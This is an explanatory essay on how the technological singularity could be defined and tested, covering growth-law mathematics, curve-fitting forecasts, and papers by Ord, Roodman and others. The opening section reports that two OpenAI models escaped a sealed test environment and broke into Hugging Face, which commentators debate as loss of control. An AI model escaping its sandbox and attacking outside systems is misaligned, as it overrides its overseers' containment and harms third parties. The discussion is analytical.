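# Testable thresholds for the technological singularity, and the problems with single-number indices of AI progress

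## What a testable definition of the singularity needs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually machine intelligence, advances so fast that human affairs no longer continue as before. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in roughly this sense in the 1950s, and the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil later popularized it. For decades it was mostly a figure of speech. Several authors have since tried to replace it with a singularity threshold, a stated condition on a measurable quantity that would count as the singularity if it were met.

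Claims in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived showed that there is no agreed threshold for it. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that on 22 July Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. In a podcast interview released three days later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said much the same and added, "This is the moment." OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. Yet according to *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as 'terrifying'* (The News International), Altman said on the same podcast that AI is moving along an exponential curve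 with no single tipping point, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the moment has come.

The psychologist Gary Marcus replied within days. He wrote in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives who used the word had defined it. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), also rejected Altman's claim, but they held that the term has a precise meaning, which is that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. Marcus's position is stronger, because Riemer and Peter also argue that asking whether humans or machines are more intelligent makes no sense, since no single scale measures both. If they are right, the first half of their definition can be neither true nor false.

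### Four senses of the word

Von Neumann's definition is the loosest. He spoke of an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. This describes a historical turning point but specifies no machine or rate of change, so someone could argue that farming or the steam engine already met it.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People now call this loop recursive self-improvement.

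In a 1993 essay, Vinge argued that past a certain point people cannot foresee events, because humans no longer shape them. He thought the event that triggered this change would probably surprise even the researchers involved. This limit on prediction depends partly on the forecaster, since a poor one reaches it early. Kurzweil instead describes the singularity as a merger of humans and machines, which he dates to around 2045, after human-level AI around 2029.

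One of these can happen without the others. People could merge with machines through brain implants without any intelligence explosion, and the future could become unpredictable for reasons unconnected with superhuman machines. Marcus checked several senses separately and found that none had been met, because people can still switch the systems off, nobody has merged with a computer, and the machines fall well short of the one Good described. Others used loss of control as the test but disagreed about the same break-in. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that the writer James Barrat sided with Altman because he thought the Hugging Face attack showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, agreed that escaping the sandbox would be part of a singularity, but he also wanted to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself, and he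 saw neither.

### A quantity and a scale

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) found three elements that careful accounts of the singularity share: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. A 2013 volume of essays that he edited with three colleagues had listed only the first two, because the editors took superintelligence as implied. The philosopher David Thorstad built on that work to give a more specific definition in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He says a singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

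Starting with the quantity is an improvement, since "it is speeding up" is neither true nor false until someone says what "it" is. Authors have chosen very different quantities. Eden's survey includes intelligence (Good), computations per second per dollar (Kurzweil), rates of economic growth (the economist Robin Hanson), total output of goods and services, and the density of energy flow through physical systems (the physicist Eric Chaisson). Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step will be a bigger break than earlier ones in cosmic history. Computation per dollar could rise a thousandfold while the rate of economic growth stayed the same, so testing one quantity does not settle whether another is accelerating.

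Thorstad's formulation is not yet testable. A testable proposal needs a named quantity, a scale for expressing it, a condition the quantity must meet, and a rule specifying which data would show whether it meets that condition.

Temperature shows why the scale matters. Sorting days into cold, mild and hot gives an ordinal scale, which preserves only order, so the classes could be numbered 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 50. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero in both Celsius and Fahrenheit is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. The kelvin scale has a true zero, which makes it a ratio scale, and on it the temperatures are 293 and 283, a ratio of about 1.04.

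Claims about superintelligence rely on all of these scales, usually implicitly. "More capable than any human" requires only a ranking. The philosopher David Chalmers pictured a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This compares two distances, so it requires an interval scale that extends to mice. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a minimum of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, but a factor of a hundred or a thousand is meaningless unless intelligence has a true zero. Thorstad, who quotes both, is willing to grant for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, but he still asks for clarification of the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years.

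Eden traces the singularity metaphor to black holes, at whose centre quantities such as density become infinite or lose their meaning. He expects IQ scores to lose their meaning in the same way for minds far above ours, so they could not confirm that a singularity had happened. A testable threshold has to be set lower, where the measure still works.

### A condition on growth

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the amount a quantity gains in a year, from relative growth, the percentage it gains. A rise from 1 to 2 is equal to a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms and to a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms. The three curves below all start at 1 and initially rise by 0.1 a year (own calculation).

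| Year | Linear: 1 + 0.1t | Exponential: e^(0.1t) | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | none |

With noisy measurements, the three quantities would be hard to tell apart for the first two years, but their doubling times differ. The linear quantity takes 10 years to double, then 20, then 40. The exponential one takes 6.9 years every time. The hyperbolic one takes 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and these intervals add up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. This is finite-time divergence, which mathematicians call "blow-up", and it is the most literal reading of "singularity". Exponential growth never diverges in finite time. It accelerates in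 absolute terms but not in relative terms, so whether it counts as "accelerating growth" depends on which is meant, and most speakers do not specify this.

Exponential growth also has no special date. Moving s years along the curve multiplies every value by the same constant, e^(0.1s), and leaves the shape unchanged. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that from any point on an exponential, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are. If Altman is right that AI follows such a curve, its shape can't be used to date the start of the singularity, and someone has to choose a level and defend it. Hyperbolic growth does have a special date, but it requires a far stronger assumption.

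Thorstad illustrates the difference in strength with examples. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent annual growth and twenty years at one doubling every two years. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value at 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Growth must also last. Many quantities climb steeply and then level off along an S-shaped, or logistic, curve, whose early part can look exponential. A condition on growth therefore needs to specify a duration or a level, because a few fast years could fit exponential, hyperbolic or logistic growth.

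### A rule for the evidence

A 1960 forecast of world population is an example of a complete threshold. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to past population figures, and the curve went to infinity in 2026. The quantity is the number of people, which is on a ratio scale, and the condition is a date. An infinite population can't be observed, but the curve also gives a value for every earlier year, so a lasting shortfall against those values would refute the forecast. Population did fall short, and the forecast failed. Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection in which population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

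Recursive self-improvement could also serve as a testable threshold, but the definition would have to say how much of it counts. It comes in degrees, so if the test is yes-or-no, observers will each draw the line for themselves. Shivam calls it a threshold that people can in principle check, because a system is either doing it or not, but the public argument of 2026 suggests that it is less clear-cut. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (Van Rooyen, 2026) reports on two South African experts who agreed on the test but disagreed on whether it had been met. The facts leave room for that disagreement. In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, which he distinguished from an AI system that updates its own code entirely on its own. Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, accept that models generate training data, tune prompts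 and write code for the software around them, but say that humans start the loop in which all of this happens. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came nearer to a usable rule when he held Altman to his own forecast that AI would do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That forecast specifies a share and a date, although "significant" still lacks a number.

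Claims about ability are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that lets people compare systems with one another or with humans. ARC-AGI consists of visual problems that a system has not met in training. According to Live Science, humans score close to 100 percent on its latest version, while the best model scored 30.2 percent on 24 July 2026; newer models have since passed that figure. A score is evidence about the singularity only if the definition fixes in advance what counts as a pass. Seth objects to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation, because what it takes to convince people keeps changing. The definition also has to state what a pass would prove. Experts think any human-level AI would pass Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions, so failing it would be evidence that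 a system is below human level, but passing it would not prove that the system has reached that level.

Bostrom doubts that we will have a rule for recognizing the singularity as it happens. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, which a falling traveller crosses without noticing any change. He may be right, but anyone who accepts this view cannot justifiably say whether we have already crossed.

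### The claim that AI exceeds human intelligence

"AI exceeds human intelligence" is the commonest short definition of the singularity, and as it stands it meets none of the four requirements.

The bare claim that AI will surpass human intelligence doesn't specify how to measure intelligence, and there are several candidates. Psychologists use IQ. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a "universal intelligence" that scores an agent by the problems it solves across environments, weighing their difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates an object), which Eden calls hard if not impossible to establish. François Chollet, who created ARC, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Marcus objects that intelligence is multidimensional, with much progress on some dimensions and less on others. One answer is a composite index, which gives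 a single number, but one that somebody has to design by putting several measures on a common scale, weighting them and combining them. Another answer is to define transformative AI by the size of its effects on society, without comparing it to humans.

The scale is also missing, and IQ illustrates why it is hard to supply. An IQ score is a person's rank within a human population, converted to a curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. On this scale, the highest scorer among eight billion people would score about 195 (own calculation). No human data give meaning to a score of 400, so the scale does not cover the range the claim is about.

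A definition that requires AI to "exceed" humans needs to specify at which tasks, which humans, and by how much. Riemer and Peter observe that AI already outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract but is very bad at things any child can do. If exceeding humans at one task is enough, AI already meets the definition, and so did pocket calculators. Good required a machine to far surpass the cleverest human at all intellectual activities. Standards between these two include the average person, the typical professional and the best expert in each field, and AI could exceed each of them in a different year.

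A testable definition of the singularity needs to specify what counts as evidence, or each side will choose its own. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* describes a second declaration by Musk, on 22 November 2026, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. Musk named no model and offered no specific evidence in the post. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Proving a theorem and learning to drive test different abilities, and Musk's declaration included no rule for deciding which one counts.

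Marcus comes closest to repairing it. Eighteen months before his reply, he made a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage over ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The number of tasks achieved is a definite quantity with a true zero, and achieving all ten is a natural condition. By Marcus's count, AI could do at most two of them in July 2026. But someone must still judge what is Nobel-calibre, and the list tests for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human expert can), which Marcus places a step before the singularity.

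## The singularity as growth that becomes infinite at a finite date

Defining the singularity as finite-time divergence requires no comparison between machines and people, because the date follows from the growth law. Whether a law has such a date depends on how strongly the quantity's current size increases its growth.

### The growth equation

The standard model is dI/dt = a I^p, where I is capability, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, a is a positive constant and p is the feedback exponent. At p = 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. At p = 2 it improves four times as fast, and at p = 0.5 about 1.4 times as fast.

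For any p other than 1, the solution takes four steps:

1. Put capability on one side and time on the other: I^(−p) dI = a dt.
2. Integrate from the start to time t: [I(t)^(1−p) − I(0)^(1−p)]/(1−p) = a t.
3. Multiply by (1−p) and rearrange: I(t)^(1−p) = I(0)^(1−p) − a(p−1)t.
4. Raise both sides to the power −1/(p−1): I(t) = [I(0)^(1−p) − a(p−1)t]^(−1/(p−1)).

If p is above 1, the bracket in the last line starts out positive and loses the same amount every year. Because the exponent outside it is negative, I grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero, which happens at

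T = I(0)^(1−p)/(a(p−1)).

If p is below 1, the bracket grows instead, and I is finite at every date. If p = 1, the integral in step 2 is a logarithm, and the solution is the exponential I(0)e^(at), which is also finite at every date.

The table uses I(0) = 1 and a = 0.5 a year (own calculation).

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
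| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 5.08 | 16.0 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 8.75 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 148 | 1,024 | none |
| 19 | 33.1 | 13,360 | 10^13 | none |

Capability diverges after 4 years at p = 1.5 and after 20 years at p = 1.1, but never at p = 1. After one year, the p = 1.5 curve is only about 8 percent above the p = 1 curve (1.78 against 1.65), even though it will diverge in three more years. The gap between p = 1.1 and p = 1 at that point is just over 1 percent, which ordinary measurement error would hide.

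The date is also very sensitive to p when p is close to 1, because p − 1 is in the denominator. An exponent of 1.05 gives 40 years, and 1.01 gives 200. If p is known only to be between 0.95 and 1.15, the singularity could be as little as 13 years away or might never happen.

The curves can be told apart sooner by their growth rates than by their levels. The yearly growth rate is a I^(p−1), so at p = 1.5 it rises from 50 percent at the start to 67 percent after one year and 200 percent after three, while at p = 1 it stays at 50 percent. After one year, the level is 8 percent higher at p = 1.5 than at p = 1, and the growth rate is a third higher.

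### A framework built on measurable terms

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) start from this equation and ask what someone would have to measure to apply it to AI, but they don't fit any data themselves.

They compute capability, I, from a fixed set of benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divide the system's loss, a measure of error, by the lowest loss they think possible. They average the logarithms of these ratios with fixed weights, reverse the sign so that less error means more capability, and shift the scale so that I = 0 on a reference date. Capability rises by one unit each time the average ratio (a weighted geometric mean) falls by a factor of e, about 2.72.

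This scale has an upper limit, which is a problem for a theory that capability becomes infinite. If losses on the reference date average ten times the floor, capability can rise by at most ln 10, or 2.3 units, before losses reach the floor (own calculation). Capability can become infinite only if the assumed floors are too high and losses can fall below them to zero, and "infinite capability" then means a perfect score on a fixed set of tests. Jafari and colleagues also count it as a singularity if capability stays finite while its rate of change becomes infinite, which is the only kind that could occur if the floors are correct.

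The Osgood condition tests whether a growth law diverges, using an integral that adds up the time a system spends at each level on its way to infinity. The system reaches infinity on a definite date if that total is finite, and never does otherwise. In the worked example with p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 1.17 years, the second 0.83 and the third 0.59. Each takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 4 years. At p = 1 every doubling takes 1.39 years and the sum has no limit (own calculation). The condition also works for laws that are not exact powers, which is useful because nobody knows the true law. If growth is always at least a I^p with p above 1, capability diverges no later than the date T.

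Jafari and colleagues calculate a total exponent by adding the direct effect of capability on its own growth to its indirect effects through compute, data and energy. Suppose the direct effect is 0.8, compute has a weight of 0.5 in the growth law, and each 1 percent of extra capability brings in 0.6 percent more compute. The total is then 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. Growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if the exponent is above 1, so this system's growth would do so if its success paid for more hardware, but not on fixed hardware (own illustration). When they turn to investment, however, Jafari and colleagues use the response of compute to capital in place of its response to capability. The two are equal only if capital grows in proportion to capability.

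One of their case studies contains a more serious error. It assumes that capital and compute become infinite at a finite date, and concludes that capability stays finite if p is 1 or less. But at p = 1 capability is the exponential of accumulated effort, which becomes infinite on that date in the case study, so capability does too (own calculation). An exponent of 1 or less rules out a singularity only while resources remain finite.

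The proposed slope test estimates p from data. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives log(dI/dt) = log a + p log I, a straight line with slope p. An observer plots the logarithm of capability's growth rate against the logarithm of capability, fits a line within a moving window of time, and checks whether the slope exceeds 1 by more than sampling error could explain. The proposal also calls for matching slopes from two separate sets of benchmarks, but the slope may still depend on the scale used to measure capability.

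They also give a formula for how many measurements the test needs. If the scatter in log growth is as large as the spread in log capability across the window, it takes about 25 independent measurements to detect p = 1.5 and about 620 to detect p = 1.1 (own calculation). These figures assume a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detection. At one measurement a month, the test would take about two years for p = 1.5 and more than fifty for p = 1.1. A longer window reduces the number of measurements needed because capability then covers a wider range, but exponents just above 1 remain the hardest to detect.

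Jafari and colleagues limit how fast a system can process information to the lowest of three physical ceilings: the rate that a facility's power allows, the rate at which data can move in and out, and the rate at which memory can supply it. The power ceiling rests on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, so one gigawatt could power roughly 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second (own calculation). Turning that into a ceiling on AI progress requires knowing how much capability each erased bit can add, and Jafari and colleagues give no value for this.

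Even with that number, a power cap would not be enough to rule out divergence. Their theorem also requires that the other factor in the growth law, which depends on capability itself, rise no faster than roughly in proportion to capability. A system that kept getting more out of each bit could have p = 1.5 at constant power and would follow the last column of the table. The ceilings can remove the feedback from buying more hardware, but the remaining feedback still depends on p.

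Jafari and colleagues specify what evidence would support or refute a singularity. Evidence for one would be a total exponent that stays above 1, beyond sampling error, over a sustained period in which no ceiling binds. Data showing that growth stays below a law whose doubling times add up to infinity would refute it under current constraints. Their criterion for certifying that no singularity is coming is weaker. In one version, it requires only such an upper limit on growth and a failure to show that p exceeds 1. Small or noisy data sets make that failure more likely, so bad data would make the second condition easier to meet. Elsewhere they state a better rule, which requires the top of the confidence range for the total exponent to be no higher than 1.

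### The "strong" singularity

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. The argument for the strong definition is that it ends disputes about where to set the threshold, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes every finite threshold.

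In the model, human engineers of fixed ability first improve AI, which grows exponentially. Once AI matches them, it takes over the engineering, and its level A follows dA/dt = k A², the growth equation with p = 2. Kendiukhov measures A by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that the human brain is 100 times faster than a leading computer of the time. Under these assumptions, AI catches up in about 10 years and becomes infinite 2.2 years later, about 12 years from the start.

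The figure of 100 comes from the middle of a wide range. Estimates of the brain's speed run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, compared with 10^17 for the supercomputer in the model. Counting from 2020, the highest estimate puts the singularity at about 2062 and the lowest at about 2005 (own calculation). Kendiukhov presents the numbers as an illustration and correctly points out that a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by less than five years. The assumed switch to p = 2 matters more. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of A, the same model has no singularity. Kendiukhov accepts that we cannot tell from the present exponential trend which law will hold after machines take over.

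The paper also acknowledges that physical limits would stop real AI from reaching infinity. As with the 1960 population forecast, the model could be tested only on the curve's values for earlier dates. Passing every threshold on one scale also does not guarantee passing the thresholds on another. Infinite processor speed, for example, would not by itself give a machine good judgement, so the strong singularity implies the weak one only if A measures intelligence.

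### Explosive growth without an infinite point

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) distinguishes super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential, from singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The two coincide in the equation dI/dt = a I^p, where any p above 1 produces both. Other laws are super-exponential without being singular. The simplest is dA/dt = A log A, the logarithmic case in Kendiukhov's model.

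Shrinking doubling times do not prove that a singularity is approaching. Under that law, going from 2 to 4 takes 0.69 units of time, from 4 to 8 takes 0.41, and from 8 to 16 takes 0.29. The times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. It grows slowly, and the first thousand doublings take about 7 units (own calculation).

In continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date occurs only in a narrow range of cases. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. An AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can contribute.

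If the generation time cannot fall below some positive minimum, no singularity is possible, however large each improvement is, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. If the system in the worked example with p = 1.5 improves only once a year, by 0.5 × I^1.5 each time, capability goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.4, 4.3 and then 8.8 in year 4, when the continuous version becomes infinite. It passes 4,000 in year 8 and 24 million in year 10 but never becomes infinite (own calculation). Jafari and colleagues also begin with separate rounds of improvement, but they reach their continuous equation by letting the time between rounds shrink to zero, which is the assumption Ord doubts.

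Ord proves that a singularity in this setting requires generation times that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, which he calls the Zeno condition, and capability that grows without bound as the rounds continue. A toy model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the early theorists of AI, meets both conditions. In his model, computers do the research that doubles computer speed, the first doubling takes 2 years, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The doubling times 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... sum to 4 years, so speed becomes infinite after 4 years.

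In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gives an example that fails the second condition. If each improvement is half the size of the last, a machine can improve itself infinitely often and never more than double its intelligence. Gains that shrink like this can't make intelligence infinite by a finite date, however fast the rounds come, and neither can huge gains that come at a fixed pace.

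Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Replacing the machines that print advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but he expects gains from that alone to run out quickly. In his preferred scenario, growth starts out exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the generation times, settles into a much faster exponential when they cannot get shorter, and levels off at some ceiling. Most of the danger would remain even if growth never became infinite. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

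His results also count against the slope test. Whether growth diverges depends on the growth law all the way to infinity, so a slope above 1 over a measured range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without an assumption about the law beyond that range. Suppose capability grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. A power law fitted to that acceleration would give a date for the singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability follows roughly e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every t. Ord accepts a slope above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Those times would be more useful to track, because growth cannot become infinite at a finite date if they always stay above some positive minimum.

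He also warns that capability can become infinite on some scales without anything impossible happening. Suppose capability is measured as the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks on a certain date, this measure becomes infinite, while the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. The system may still be poor at everything outside those tasks.

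### Dates from fitted curves

Other authors have started from historical data and worked out a date. The oldest and best-known example is the 1960 population forecast by Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. The usual model of the time assumed that crowding slows growth. They assumed the reverse for humans, because people communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population gets better at keeping itself alive. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

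N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. The fraction 0.87 of a year puts the divergence at 13 November 2026, a Friday. In terms of the growth equation, p is about 2.01 (own calculation). The stated errors were 5.5 years on the date, 0.14 × 10^11 on the first constant and 0.009 on the exponent, and the typical deviation of the data from the curve was about 7 percent.

The formula gives 2.79 billion people for 1960 (own calculation), about 7 percent below the actual figure of 3 billion reported in 112.ua's *The End of the World on November 13, 2026*. It gives 5.64 billion for 1994, when the actual population was still higher, according to the mathematician Brad Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. For 2020 it gives 26.6 billion, but the actual population was about 7.8 billion. Moving the date when the formula becomes infinite ten years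 later, about the margin Von Foerster and colleagues allowed, still gives 10.9 billion for 2020 (own calculation).

The growth rate departed from the forecast before the population total did. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). The formula requires the rate to keep rising, to 3.0 percent in 1994 and 14.4 percent in 2020 (own calculation). In 1994 the population total was still consistent with the forecast, although growth had been slowing for a quarter of a century.

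To support their date, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years using the data of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking errors show only that the curve described the past well, and the stated error of 5.5 years assumes that the curve keeps its form. People began having fewer children, which a more precise fit to the old curve could not have predicted. The formula also fails when extended backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, which is much longer than any accepted age of the universe.

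Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, built a more careful model of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), models the growth rate as proportional to output raised to a power B, plus a constant term and random shocks. The best estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which makes p about 1.55. The shocks allow many different paths, and Roodman hoped they would make an explosion possible but not certain.

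Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model diverges in a median year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side, and the probability that it never diverges is about 10^(−69). The calculation includes random events and uncertainty about the constants, but it assumes the equation itself is right, and the 1960 forecast failed because its equation was wrong.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to earlier data and comparing the next observation with its predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, because the Industrial Revolution was faster than earlier history suggested. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. A smooth hyperbola with his exponent and a divergence in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, whereas output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average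 of 3.7 percent a year (own calculation). Much like world population in 1994, world output is still close to the curve, but its growth rate has fallen behind. This is a reason to doubt the 2047 date but does not refute it, because Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation.

Roodman bases his case for taking the model seriously on economic theory as well as on the model's fit to the data. In standard growth models, if technology and the other inputs all respond to output, growth almost never settles at a steady rate, and economists get steady growth by assuming it. However, output per person in the United States has grown at about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, whereas hyperbolic growth would have sped up. Roodman admits that theory explains this steadiness poorly and suggests that it could be a temporary departure lasting a century or two.

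In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), Cam Pedersen fitted a hyperbola of the form k/(T − t) + c to each of five data series about AI, half as a joke. The series were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge), the amount of AI-generated text a dollar buys, the intervals between major model releases, the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

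Fitting all five series together produced no date. The best fit always put T as late as the search allowed, because a hyperbola whose infinite point is very far away is almost a straight line over a few years, and a straight line fits noisy data well. Pedersen then looked for series whose fit was best at some finite T and got worse on either side. Only the count of papers behaved that way, and it gave a date in 2034. Without that series, the date returned to the latest one the search allowed. Pedersen later corrected three wrong MMLU scores that a reader had found, but the date did not change because MMLU had never influenced it.

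Pedersen concludes that human excitement is accelerating while machines improve at a constant rate, but the constant rate does not follow from the fits. Pedersen fitted the logarithm of text per dollar, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so they would level off even if the models improved ever faster. The Copilot series had only two data points, which any hyperbola of this form can fit perfectly. Pedersen also did not compare the hyperbola for the paper count with an exponential or an S-shaped curve, either of which could also bend upwards over a few years. The exercise is still instructive, because a less candid author could have published the date from the combined fit without mentioning that it was the edge of the search range.

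### What a predicted infinity can mean

Many proponents of the singularity argue only for exponential growth. Walsh objects that this is not a mathematical singularity, because an exponential curve has no special date. The computer scientist Ed Felten adds, in a blog post for Princeton CITP titled *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, that exponential growth is common in nature and society. A bank account at 1 percent interest grows exponentially, but nobody expects it to transform the world on a particular day.

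Felten's further claim that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially is too strong. In a comment under the post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and later 1 percent. Roodman's long series for world output shows the same pattern. But Felten is right that even super-exponential growth need not produce a literal singularity, as Ord's examples show. The objection refutes the claim that an exponential trend contains a singularity date, but leaves open whether AI will follow some other growth law.

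Defenders of fitted divergences need not believe that population or intelligence will become infinite. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote in 2001 that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Ord compares them to singularities in physics, which show where a model must break down and something it leaves out must take over. A hyperbola can describe growth well for a while, just as an exponential can describe the start of an epidemic that later levels off. If the hyperbola fits, some new influence has to appear before T.

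The reply is correct, but the deadline is weak evidence of what will happen or when. Roodman considers his result compatible with a great acceleration, most plausibly caused by AI, and also with a collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. World population did neither. It left its hyperbolic curve because its growth began to slow in the late 1960s, more than half a century before the date at which the curve becomes infinite.

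## The singularity as AI research that accelerates itself

Whether growth diverges depends on the feedback exponent p, but AI has never done all the research that improves AI, so nobody can measure p under those conditions. Several economists and forecasters instead estimate how quickly returns diminish when people do the research, then calculate what would happen if AI took over. They estimate the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Software efficiency is the amount of work that AI can do on a given stock of chips.

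### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Suppose r is 2. Doubling the total amount of research on AI software then doubles efficiency twice, a fourfold gain. If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple before efficiency doubles once. The effect of handing the research to AI follows in three steps:

1. To double efficiency, researchers have to multiply cumulative research by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
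2. When AI does the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research a month.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before.

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last, but AI does research twice as fast, so it takes only 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, as in the table (own calculation), all the doublings together take 9.2 months. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research as the last and 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down.

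| r | p | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months to a thousandfold gain | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 1,023 | never |
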